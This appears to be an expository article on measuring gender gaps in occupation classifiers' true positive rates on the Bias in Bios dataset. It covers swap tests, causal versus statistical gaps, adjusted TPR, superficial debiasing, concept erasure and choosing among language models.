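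None of these studies measured TPR gaps on biographies, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. It is therefore sensible to compute the gap with several reasonable prompts and report the average and range. Repeating one prompt shows how much of that range is ordinary randomness, which can be a lot. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), changing people's identities altered 10.88% of DeepSeek-R1's judgements, compared with a baseline of 9.00% for repeated runs. *Position* (2026) adds that nobody can reproduce a gap, or compare it with another, without knowing the prompts and generation settings.

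### A procedure for testers

1. Before looking at the results, decide how small a gap matters. At a TPR of 70%, a margin of ±10 points requires about 160 people of each gender in a class, and a margin of ±5 points requires about 650. If one gender is plentiful, about 80 or 320 of the other are enough.
2. For each class and gender, count the people the classifier recognized and the people it missed, leaving out any copies added by oversampling. Ferrara and colleagues use the standard formula only if all four counts are at least 30, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. At a TPR of 70%, this means at least 100 people of each gender. In their data, the number of disparities found hardly changed with any minimum from 10 upwards, so 30 is a cautious choice.
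3. Publish the gap for every class with its 95% interval and the four counts. An interval that includes zero does not show that the gap is zero. To claim that a gap is under 5 points, the whole interval must lie between −5 and +5.
4. Apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction before naming particular occupations as biased.
5. Report the corrected RMS gap beside the uncorrected one, with a double-corrected bootstrap interval.
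6. Repeat the test over several training runs, or several prompts for a language model, and report this variation separately from the margin of error.

Classes that are too small need more data, some of which may already be available. A prompted language model needs no training set, so a tester can use all 136 female rappers in the dataset instead of 34, which halves the gap's margin of error to about 8 points. Cross-validation has a similar effect for a trained classifier. The tester splits the data into four parts and trains four classifiers, testing each on the part left out of its training. The result describes the training method rather than any one classifier.

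If the class is still too small, the tester should publish its counts and interval but draw no conclusion about it. Merging rappers with DJs would give a narrower interval, but opposite gaps in the two occupations could cancel out. A summary can reasonably leave out small classes if the report names them. Jourdan and colleagues did this with rappers, DJs and paralegals, which had too few predictions for one gender even in samples of 120,000 biographies. These occupations are among those with the fewest women or the fewest men, so a summary without them may miss some of the largest gaps.

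## Finding out why a gap exists

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their simplest classifier had a TPR gap of −16.5 points for surgeons, meaning it missed female surgeons more often than male ones. Three different causes can produce such a gap, and each needs a different test. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes the common practice of taking any such gap as evidence of unfairness, whatever its cause.

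| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier reacts to gender words | It answers "surgeon" if the text has "he" and "nurse" if the same text has "she" | Change only the gender words |
| It reacts to other words that go with gender (proxy words) | It answers "surgeon" less often if the text mentions a husband | Delete the gender words and see what gap remains, then change the suspected proxy words |
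| The texts about women and men differ in content or difficulty | The biographies of female surgeons say less about operations | Compare women and men whose texts contain equally strong evidence |

### Changing only the gender words

De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a gender-swap test on their whole test set, replacing each pronoun and title with its counterpart for the other gender and deleting the first names. The prediction changed for 5.5% of the biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the recurrent network. Everything else in the texts stayed the same, so the classifiers' predictions depended partly on gender words. Some of the changes may come from deleting the names.

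The researchers then looked for biographies that the bag-of-words classifier got wrong with the original gender words and right after the swap. These are some of the most common cases:

| Biographies of | Wrong label before the swap | Correct label after the swap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Attorney | Paralegal | 7.1% |
| Men | Architect | Interior designer | 4.7% |
| Men | Professor | Dietitian | 4.3% |
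| Women | Model | Rapper | 14.7% |
| Women | Teacher | Pastor | 8.5% |
| Women | Professor | Surgeon | 4.8% |
| Women | Physician | Surgeon | 3.8% |

The figures in the last column look like shares of all the men or women in the occupation. For example, 14.7% is 5 out of 34, and the test set has about 34 female rappers. The paper instead defines them as shares of the biographies that became correct after the swap. That definition can't be right, because the shares for the 27 possible wrong labels would then add up to 100% for each occupation. Nearly every occupation would have at least one share of 3.7% or more, but only three pairs in the whole list for men reach that level.

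If so, the last two rows help explain the gap for surgeons. If their biographies used male gender words, the classifier would recognize at least another 8.6% of the female surgeons, minus any whom the swap causes it to miss. That is about half of the 16.5-point gap, so the other half would have to come from something else in the biographies.

### What a swap cannot show about a real person

A swap test shows which occupation the classifier would predict if a biography used the other gender's words. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that this differs from asking what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. They consider that question more interesting, but answering it would also mean changing everything else that goes with gender.

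Suppose a surgeon's biography reads "She trained at a women's college and lives with her husband." Swapping the pronouns gives "He trained at a women's college and lives with his husband." A male surgeon with a similar career would have a different biography. He would have trained somewhere else, and he might have chosen another specialty or described his work differently. No list of word pairs can produce that biography, and nobody knows exactly what it would contain.

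Swapping the gender words in a text can show that a classifier's prediction depends on them, which is hard to defend when the task is to identify someone's occupation. But even if no prediction changes, the classifier may still miss more women than men.

### What remains after scrubbing

When De-Arteaga and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on biographies with first names, pronouns and titles removed, the gaps shrank while accuracy stayed roughly the same. These words had therefore widened the gaps while adding little to accuracy. The gap was still very large for some occupations.

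If the biographies of female and male surgeons differed only in the deleted words, the two sets of scrubbed biographies would look alike. Any classifier would then have the same TPR for both, apart from random variation, and nobody could do better than chance at guessing a surgeon's gender from a scrubbed biography.

They tested whether the scrubbed biographies still revealed gender by training new classifiers to predict it. They used the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender and took 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each, 42,000 in all, so that a person's occupation gave no clue to their gender. A bag-of-words classifier predicted gender correctly for 65.5% of the test biographies and a recurrent network for 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance. A stronger model might do better, so these figures are a minimum for how much information about gender is left.

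This shows that the information is available, but not that an occupation classifier uses it. To test whether it does, De-Arteaga and colleagues examined the recurrent network's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the prediction. The words with the most weight in predicting gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". When the network predicted occupations instead, "women" received more weight in the scrubbed texts than in the originals for every occupation, which suggests that the network used the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns. The weights of "husband" and "wife" shifted less.

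The word "women" received some attention weight even in occupations with little or no TPR gap, so a classifier can use information about gender without creating a gap. Attention weights also don't show whether a word makes "surgeon" more or less likely. A more direct test is to delete or replace the suspected proxy words and see whether the predictions change.

Proxies for gender are not always obvious. The word "women" may appear in a biography because the person belongs to a women's club or because she specializes in women's health, and only the second is relevant to her occupation. A tester can check whether the word still helps to separate surgeons from other people when all the biographies are of women. If it helps only when women and men are mixed together, it is probably a proxy for gender.

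When the network trained on scrubbed texts received biographies with the pronouns left in, it gave "she" much more weight than the network trained on the original texts did, although it had never seen the word in training. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word embeddings the network started with, which place "she" near related words. Anyone who trains a classifier on scrubbed texts should therefore also scrub the texts it classifies.

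### Statistical and causal gaps

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, distinguish two kinds of gap. A statistical gap compares different people, such as the female surgeons and the male surgeons in a test set. All the gaps in the earlier sections are of this kind, except those from tests that put different gender words into the same text. A causal gap compares each text with its gender-swapped version. For surgeons, the causal TPR gap is

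TPR when every surgeon's biography has female words − TPR when every surgeon's biography has male words

An invented example shows how the two are related. A test set has equal numbers of female and male surgeons, and the tester runs every biography with both sets of gender words. These are the TPRs:

| | Women's biographies | Men's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| With female words | 60% | 75% |
| With male words | 65% | 80% |

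The statistical gap uses only the original versions, so it is 60% minus 80%, or −20 points. The causal gap is −5 points, because female words lower the TPR by 5 points in both columns. The remaining −15 points are the difference between the columns within each row, and they come from the proxy words, content or difficulty of the rest of the text. In real data, gender words may affect one column more than the other, in which case it is best to publish all four TPRs.

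Chen and colleagues measured the statistical and causal gaps of two small language models, BERT and ALBERT, on Bias in Bios. The causal gap was closer to zero than the statistical gap for nearly all occupations. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier and then set the weights of all its gender words to zero. This necessarily made every causal gap exactly zero, but most occupations still had a statistical gap.

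The two gaps can have opposite signs. In the bag-of-words analysis, the statistical gap for physicians was +10.5 points and the causal gap was −0.5. For pastors, the gaps were +1.3 and −8.8 points. The classifier recognized female pastors about as often as male ones, even though female words made it much less likely to answer "pastor". Something else in the women's biographies must have offset this effect. A tester who looked only at the statistical gap would have missed it.

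Causal gaps compare each text with a swapped copy of itself, so chance differences between the women and men in the sample cancel out. But the gaps depend on which words are swapped. The list that Chen and colleagues print contains pronouns and titles but no first names, so a text about a woman called Nancy becomes a text about a man called Nancy. The name may still indicate a woman to the classifier, which would make the causal gaps too small.

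### Does reducing one gap reduce the other?

Chen and colleagues trained BERT in several ways to find out why the gaps exist. One method adds a gender-swapped copy of every training text. Another, reweighting, gives more weight to rare combinations of occupation and gender, such as male nurses. The table shows RMS gaps in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Statistical TPR gap | Causal TPR gap |
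|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| With swapped copies | 95.7% | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| With reweighting | 95.5% | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| With both | 95.8% | 4.6 | 0.1 |

The accuracy is high because the researchers kept the first sentence of each biography and blanked out only the occupation. The gaps they measured are therefore not comparable with those from other studies of Bias in Bios.

Adding swapped copies removed about 90% of the causal gap but only 13% of the statistical one, and a drop that small could be due to variation between training runs. The causal result is less impressive than it looks, because the method trains BERT on the same word swaps used to measure the causal gap. Reweighting reduced both gaps substantially, so on this task reducing the statistical gap also reduced the causal one.

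On a second task, detecting toxic online comments that mention women or men, reweighting widened the causal gap. With ordinary training, the TPR was 2.8 points lower for toxic comments about women than for those about men (the statistical gap), but a toxic comment was 2.3 points more likely to be detected with female words in it than with male words (the causal gap). Reweighting moved the statistical gap from −2.8 to +2.1 points and the causal gap from +2.3 to +4.9.

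Reweighting probably made BERT flag comments about women more often. In the training data, 10% of the comments about women were toxic, compared with 12% of those about men, and reweighting compensates for such differences. Both gaps therefore rose. The statistical gap started below zero, so the rise at first brought it closer to zero, but the causal gap started above zero and moved further away.

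The statistical gaps on this task are weak evidence, however, because the test set has only about 320 toxic comments about women and 270 about men. If the TPR is around 70%, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. The causal gap is less affected by this problem, so the rise from +2.3 to +4.9 points is the more convincing result.

### A swap test for fake-news detection

Newer language models still react to gender words. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, asked six models from 2024 and 2025 whether statements were true or false. The statements came from LIAR, a dataset of short claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Each prompt gave a statement and a neutral, male or female version of the speaker's job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" or "Assemblywoman".

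The researchers excluded statements that revealed the speaker's gender in some other way. That left 8,243 statements, of which 3,438 were false. They ran every model five times. In one example, GPT-4.1 Mini correctly rejected the claim that Abraham Lincoln "tried to arm the slaves" when it came from a female judge or a judge of unstated gender, but accepted it from a male judge.

Switching between the male and female titles changed the verdict on 6.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) to 23.6% (Llama-3.2 3B) of statements. The three versions of a statement did not all get the same verdict in 9.8% (Qwen-3 14B) to 35.1% (Llama-3.2 3B) of cases. Five of the six models were less consistent on true statements than on false ones.

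These percentages probably overstate the effect of gender. The models ran on their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, and Chalehchaleh and colleagues do not report how often a verdict changed when the prompt stayed the same. They could have measured this by comparing their five runs, which all contain the same prompts. For Llama-3.2 3B, all three comparisons (neutral with male, neutral with female and male with female) gave between 23.1% and 23.6%, a pattern that randomness alone could produce.

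The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes should cancel out. The table shows the share of statements that each model called false with a female title, minus the share with a male title.

| Model | Gap in "false" verdicts, female minus male |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.3 points |
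| Qwen-3 14B | +0.7 points |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.8 points |

All of these gaps except GPT-4.1 Mini's are statistically significant, but they are far smaller than the shares of changed verdicts. Llama-3.2 3B changed almost a quarter of its verdicts, but nearly as many changes favored men as women. In this study, the TPR is the share of false statements that a model calls false, and the FPR is the share of true statements that it calls false. The gaps in both rates were also small, at most 2.8 points in either direction for any model.

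The results for neutral titles show why a tester should compare female words with male words rather than with neutral ones. For 7.4% of statements, GPT-4.1 Mini's male and female verdicts agreed with each other but not with the neutral verdict. Only the male verdict differed for 3.0% of statements, and only the female verdict for 3.5%. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suspect that explicit gender words trigger the model's safety training. A simpler possibility is that the model reacts to the unusual extra word in "male judge" and "female judge".

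All of these are causal gaps, since the statements are identical for women and men. A statistical comparison would have been hard to interpret because the speakers had said different things, and some claims are harder to check than others. It would also have had only 110 statements that originally had a female job title, and 57.3% of these were false, compared with 43.8% of those with a male title.

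### When one gender's cases are harder

One objection to equal opportunity itself is based on differences in difficulty. Hegarty, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences*, point out that TPRs can differ even if a model estimates everyone's risk equally well. They work on medical predictions, such as which hospital patients are likely to die within six months and should see a palliative care team. debugndiscover's *intro to atpr part1*, a blog post by a collaborator of some of the team, describes a hypothetical hospital where such a model flags a smaller share of the women who die than of the men, because more of the women had low predicted risks, even though women and men with the same risk receive the same treatment.

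The argument carries over to surgeons if we replace the risk of death with the chance, judging by the classifier's score, that a person is a surgeon. In this invented example, the classifier answers "surgeon" when that chance is above 50%:

| Chance of being a surgeon | Women: biographies | Women: surgeons | Men: biographies | Men: surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 200 | 180 |

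The classifier recognizes 90 of the 150 female surgeons (60%) and 180 of the 210 male surgeons (86%), a gap of −26 points. Women and men in the same row get the same answer, but there is a gap because a larger share of the women have biographies that give weak evidence of their occupation.

To remove this effect, Hegarty and colleagues propose the adjusted TPR (aTPR), which estimates what a group's TPR would be if it had the same distribution of risk as a reference group. debugndiscover's *intro to atpr part2* sets out the steps:

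1. For each gender, estimate how often people with a given score really belong to the class. Call this chance *r*.
2. Give each person a weight *w*, which is the share of the reference group with that value of *r* divided by the share of the person's own group with it.
3. Calculate adjusted TPR = (Σ *wr* over the people whom the classifier puts in the class) / (Σ *wr* over everyone in the group).

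If men are the reference group, women in the 30% row get a weight of (1/3) / (2/3), or 0.5, and women in the 90% row get a weight of 2. The 60 correctly classified women in the first row then count as 30, and the 90 in the second count as 180. The adjusted TPR for women is 210 / 300, or 70%, the same as for men.

Now suppose the classifier had rejected half of the women in the 90% row by scoring them too low. Their adjusted TPR would be only 43%, and a gap of −43 points would remain. The blog's printed formula mistakenly applies the cut-off to *r* instead of the classifier's own score. Code that follows it would give every group the same adjusted TPR, whatever the classifier does, as long as the groups' values of *r* overlap.

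Imperfect classifiers can be expected to have lower TPRs for a group with a lower base rate. A theorem in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) gives the conditions under which such a group can have a TPR at least as high as the other group's. One condition is that the group makes up a larger share of the people the classifier accepts than of the people who really belong to the class.

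But a small adjusted gap doesn't rule out a problem with the classifier. The chance *r* depends on the classifier's own scores, which may be less informative for women. If the classifier learned mostly from men's biographies, it might miss evidence that is typical of female surgeons and put most of them in the 30% row. The 30% would still be accurate as an average, so the adjustment would wrongly attribute the resulting errors to the women's biographies. To check for this, a tester can give the same texts to human readers or to a better classifier. If they recognize the female surgeons easily, the texts contained enough evidence and the original classifier missed it.

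The adjustment can also hide a reaction to gender words. In the earlier example of an unclear hospital biography, the most accurate guess is "nurse" with "she" and "surgeon" with "he". A classifier that follows this pattern gives the woman a lower chance of being a surgeon, which counts as a real difference in risk in the adjusted TPR. A swap test would show that the classifier is reacting to the pronoun.

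The method also requires scores, which a language model that answers with a single word does not provide. It needs enough women and men at each level of *r*, and about 34 female rappers are too few for that. The result also depends on the reference group and the cut-off.

### The harm to the person passed over

Defenders of equal opportunity can reply that a qualified person who is wrongly passed over loses the same chance whatever the cause. A recruiter who relies on the classifier will not find the 60 female surgeons in the 30% row, and they lose that chance even though the classifier would also have missed a man with an equally vague biography.

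Medical researchers who choose the TPR often reason this way. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) treats it as the more ethically appropriate measure for a hospital alarm system because a missed case can be fatal. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) uses it to compare two versions of a calculator for urinary tract infections, on the grounds that children with an infection should have an equal chance of being identified, regardless of race.

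In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen questions the view that an algorithm is fair as long as a given score means the same probability for every group. This view is close to the one behind the adjusted TPR. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not judge ordinary hiring by this standard, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be judged differently.

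The reply is convincing about the harm, but the cause still matters for deciding what to do. In the surgeon example, the classifier would have to accept about two thirds of the women in the 30% row to reach a TPR of 86% for women, while still rejecting men with the same chance of being surgeons. Most of the extra women it labeled "surgeon" would not be surgeons. Asking for longer biographies would help the overlooked women without either problem. If a swap test had shown that the classifier was reacting to "she", longer biographies might not be enough, and the developers would need to change the classifier.

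debugndiscover recommends reporting the raw gap and the adjusted gap together, since the raw gap describes what patients experience. For a text classifier, the causal gap belongs beside them, because neither of the other two can show whether a single pronoun changed the answer.

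## Using the gaps to judge a repaired model

Researchers usually test a method for reducing bias by training one classifier with it and one without, then comparing the gaps. If the gaps shrink and accuracy holds up, they conclude that the method worked, but that conclusion can be wrong even when both results are correct.

### Four training sets, forty classifiers

Orgad and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict occupations from four versions of the Bias in Bios training data. One was the original. Another was scrubbed, and this time the deleted words included "husband" and "wife". The other two had equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, one through oversampling and the other through subsampling. They trained ten classifiers on each version with different random seeds, and tested all of them on balanced test sets. These are the averages:

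| | Original | Scrubbed | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| Gap correlation, TPR | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Sum of absolute gaps, TPR | 2.39 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 1.60 |
| Sum of absolute gaps, FPR | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.030 |

Subsampling looks clearly best. It more than halved the gap correlation and cut the sum of TPR gaps by a third, with no loss of accuracy. Some of the remaining sum of 1.60 is probably due to chance, which inflates any sum of absolute gaps.

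### Retraining only the last layer

RoBERTa turns a biography into a list of numbers, called its representation. A last layer then turns those numbers into a score for each occupation. Subsampling could have changed the representation, the last layer or both. To find out which, the researchers trained a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data while keeping the rest of each model fixed.

| After retraining | Original | Scrubbed | Oversampled | Subsampled |
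|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap correlation, TPR | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Sum of absolute gaps, TPR | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.59 | 2.16 |

The gap correlation of the subsampled models rose from 0.32 back to 0.70, so most of the improvement had been in the last layer. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Scrubbing had achieved less, but its effect lasted. The oversampled models ended up with larger gaps than the untreated models.

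Another experiment confirms that the last layer alone can substantially reduce the gaps. The researchers kept the representations of the released RoBERTa model fixed and trained only a last layer. Training it on subsampled data instead of the original data lowered the gap correlation from 0.84 to 0.16 and the sum of TPR gaps from 3.09 to 1.62.

A "superficial" repair still helps someone who uses the classifier as it stands. A recruiter, for example, has no reason to retrain the last layer on unbalanced data, so the smaller gaps are real for them. A superficial repair becomes a problem when a developer downloads a "debiased" model and gives it a new last layer for another task. Orgad and colleagues accept methods like subsampling but advise developers to inspect such models before reusing them.

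### Measuring the gender information inside a model

The researchers also looked for a warning sign inside the models by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a person's gender from the representation. A probe's accuracy can be misleading because the probe may memorize examples, so they measured how quickly it learned. They trained it on 2% of the data, then 3%, 4.4% and so on, each time scoring its predictions on examples it had not yet seen.

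The score is based on how many bits it takes to record everyone's gender with the help of the probe's predictions. Without help, it takes one bit per person if women and men are equally common. The better the predictions, the fewer bits are necessary:

compression = bits needed without the probe / bits needed with it

Compression was 4.12 for models trained on the original data, which means about a quarter of a bit per person. It was 1.70 after scrubbing, 3.57 after subsampling and 8.52 after oversampling. The difference between 3.57 and 4.12 was not statistically significant, so a developer using this test would have seen that subsampling had left the gender information in place. The four kinds of model rank in the same order by compression as by their sum of TPR gaps after retraining.

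Compression measures the information available to a classifier, whether or not the classifier uses it. An untrained RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61, higher than all the trained classifiers except the oversampled ones. This is presumably because even random weights produce different numbers for "she" and "he".

To see how well compression tracks bias, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. For the sum of TPR gaps, r² was 0.05 before retraining and 0.45 after it. For their measure of sufficiency, it rose from 0.20 to 0.57. CEAT, an adaptation of WEAT to models like RoBERTa, did much worse, with an r² below 0.1 for every measure. However, the 40 models came from only four training methods, which weakens the evidence for compression. With another language model, DeBERTa, the r² for sufficiency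 after retraining was only 0.25.

Orgad and Belinkov then repeated the analysis, still measuring sufficiency on Bias in Bios but measuring compression on sentences from WinoBias. The r² fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and it was no higher than 0.03 for any of the nine measures they tried. They conclude that an internal test should use data close to the model's task.

The drop may also reflect a change in what the probe had to predict. In the earlier study, the WinoBias probe was given sentences with the pronouns hidden and predicted which gender people associate with an occupation, rather than a person's gender. If the follow-up used the same probe, both the task and the data changed. In either case, a low compression score on one dataset does not guarantee that a model will be fair on another.

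### A repair that lasted better

Orgad and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on coreference resolution, using a RoBERTa-based system and WinoBias. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts reduced the stereotype gap in F1 from 6.63 to 2.30 points, and F1 on ordinary text rose slightly, from 76.4 to 77.2.

Retraining the last layer on the original texts left a gap of 3.67 points, about 40% smaller than the 6.07 points for a system trained without swapped copies. Training on swapped copies had therefore changed the representations too. Compression also fell, from 1.98 to 1.50, which supports this conclusion.

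They also tried removing names from the training texts. This did not help by itself, and combining it with the swapped copies made no visible difference at first (2.42 points against 2.30). But after retraining, the combination had the smaller gap, 2.86 points against 3.67. A developer who tested only the finished system, without retraining it, would have had no reason to remove the names.

### How the choice of measure picks the winner

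In the first table, oversampling lowered the sum of TPR gaps by 10% but raised the sum of FPR gaps by 13%, and both changes were statistically significant. A paper could therefore describe oversampling as a modest success or a failure, depending on which sum it reported. The 2026 comparison of methods on two Llama models had the same problem with two summaries of the TPR gaps.

Most researchers at the time reported too few measures for readers to notice such conflicts. In 2022, Orgad and Belinkov surveyed 36 papers (their list contains 37) on reducing gender bias and counted how many measures of a model's behavior on a task each one reported. Thirteen reported none, 22 reported between one and three, and only two reported more. One of those two, the study by Orgad and colleagues, reported ten. Researchers rarely explained why they had chosen a particular measure.

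A method that does nothing has roughly an even chance of lowering any given measure. If a researcher tries three unrelated measures, the chance that at least one improves is about 7 in 8. Real measures are related, which reduces the problem but does not remove it if the researcher chooses what to report after seeing the results.

Orgad and Belinkov recommend either reporting many measures or justifying the choice of one by the harm it captures. They suggest that a TPR gap may matter more than an FPR gap for a CV filter, because it concerns qualified candidates whom the filter rejects. That argument is much more convincing if the researcher makes it before running the experiment.

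### Trading accuracy for smaller gaps

Many methods have a setting that controls how much accuracy to give up for smaller gaps. INLP, for example, repeatedly finds and removes the direction in the representation that best reveals someone's group. Each round tends to shrink the gaps and lower accuracy. A method can therefore produce a range of classifiers, which form a curve of accuracy against gap size. To compare two methods, a researcher usually picks one point on each curve.

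Han and colleagues show how much depends on that pick. They tested INLP and three versions of adversarial training, in which a model learns to hide the group from a second network that tries to guess it. They used Bias in Bios with four groups, defined by gender and economic status. They scored each classifier by its distance from perfection:

distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²)

Fairness here is 1 minus a root mean square of the TPR gaps over occupations. The unmodified classifier had an accuracy of 82% and a fairness of 58%, which gives a distance of 0.457. The table shows the distances multiplied by 100. Lower is better except in the last row. ADV is the basic adversarial method, and DADV and A-ADV are later variants.

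| How the researcher picks the setting | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| No pick: area under the curve (higher is better) | 39.8 | 43.6 | **44.5** | 44.0 |

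Each of the four methods is best under at least one rule. Selecting for the highest fairness is especially risky. A program that called everyone a professor would have no TPR gaps, an accuracy of about 30% and a distance of about 70, which is suspiciously close to INLP's 70.2.

Han and colleagues propose comparing the areas under the whole curves, so that nobody has to pick a setting. Suppose method A can reach 80% accuracy with 70% fairness, or 70% accuracy with 90% fairness. Method B can reach the same two accuracies with 60% and 95% fairness. If we draw each curve as steps, the areas are

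A: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.70

B: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.725

B has the larger total area, but most of it comes from accuracies below 70%, which a user might never accept. Above 70%, A has the larger area, 0.07 compared with 0.06 for B. Han and colleagues allow for this with a partial area, which counts only the range of accuracy or fairness that a user would tolerate. The user still has to set the limit, and a researcher could choose one that favors a particular method. The area also depends on how the fairness score combines the gaps.

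It is best suited to comparing methods in general. A company that will deploy a single classifier should decide how much loss of accuracy it can accept and compare the classifiers that stay within that limit.

### Erasing gender from the representation

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) tries to change the representation itself, which should avoid the weakness that the retraining test exposed. The method trains an encoder that turns a language model's representation into a shorter code, and a decoder that rebuilds the representation from the code plus a gender label. The code does not need to contain gender because the decoder receives it separately. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt representation and any statistical dependence between the code and gender.

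The researchers judge erasure by training new classifiers on the codes. With BERT on Bias in Bios, a new classifier guessed gender with only about 56% accuracy, where always answering "male" would give 53.7%. Another still predicted occupation with 74% accuracy, compared with 80.5% from the original representations. At a similar level of erasure, the best earlier method gave 61% accuracy on occupation. These figures are probably better than a typical run would give, because the researchers report the best of five runs for every method.

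Some loss of occupation accuracy is unavoidable here. Someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess their gender correctly a little over 60% of the time, judging by each occupation's size and share of women. A code that lowers gender accuracy to 56% must therefore lose some information about occupation. With a Llama model, the researchers stopped at a gender accuracy of about 63% and kept occupation accuracy at 81%, close to the original 83%.

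Erasure and equal opportunity are different goals. A perfect occupation classifier has no TPR gaps, yet its predictions reveal a good deal about gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that erasure does not guarantee fairness, and they do not report TPR gaps for it on Bias in Bios.

They do report RMS gaps for steering, which uses the same decoder with the opposite gender label. They converted women's representations into male ones and passed them to an occupation classifier trained on the originals. For comparison, they tried mean matching, which shifts women's representations so that their average equals men's, and a version that also matches how the representations vary. The RMS gaps are in percentage points:

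| | Mean matching | Matching mean and variation | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.9 | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 11.5 | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 14.1 | 9.7 |

The decoder has the smallest gap every time, but it beats simple mean matching by at most half a point, which is too little to rank them without margins of error. The table also has no figure for unmodified representations, so we can't tell whether any of the methods reduced the gap. The researchers did report that figure in a similar experiment on toxic and harmless prompts, where conversion lowered the RMS gap from 19.5 to 8.0 points.

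A test on Llama-2-7B gives better evidence of a difference. After conversion, the model's own last layer favored words of the new gender in 81% to 93% of cases with three simpler methods and in 99% with the decoder. New classifiers trained to recover the person's original gender were right 78.1% of the time on untouched representations, 63.3% after the decoder, and between 89% and 99% after the simpler methods. The simpler methods had therefore changed which words the existing layer favored while making the original gender easier to recover. However, the decoder also lowered the accuracy of predicting occupations from 56.2% to 49.5%.

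### Choosing among 16 language models

Users of language models often choose between finished models rather than repair one. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, from October 2026, treats this as a trade-off too. It gives each model a score:

score = accuracy − λ × gap − cost

The user sets λ, which is the number of points of accuracy that one point of gap is worth. For the 16 open models tested on Bias in Bios, the costs were equal, and only three models were ever the best choice:

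| | Accuracy | Gap | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5% | below 2.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7% | between 2.77 and 5.14 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3% | above 5.14 |

This gap compares the predicted occupations of women and men without using gold labels, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 23% on this dataset. If λ is above roughly 7, the score ranks SmolLM2-1.7B, which misclassifies about 71% of the biographies, above a perfect classifier. Someone who cares a lot about fairness would set a high λ and get the most misleading rankings.

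The study's main contribution is a way to choose a model without running all of them on every text. For each new biography, the algorithm uses the results so far to draw a plausible accuracy and gap for each model, then picks the model with the best score. As evidence accumulates, it settles on good models. When only accuracy counted, it lost an average of 0.5 points over 50,000 biographies compared with using the best model throughout, while taking turns among the models lost 17.8 points.

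This gap is practical here because the algorithm can update it as soon as a model makes a prediction, while the gold label may arrive much later or not at all. According to the paper, the same algorithm could use equal opportunity instead if it waited for the gold labels. These labels were available in this experiment because the researchers needed them to calculate accuracy.

Rare groups would be the harder problem. Only about one in 2,900 biographies in the dataset describes a female rapper, so a stream of 50,000 biographies would contain about 17, divided among 16 models.
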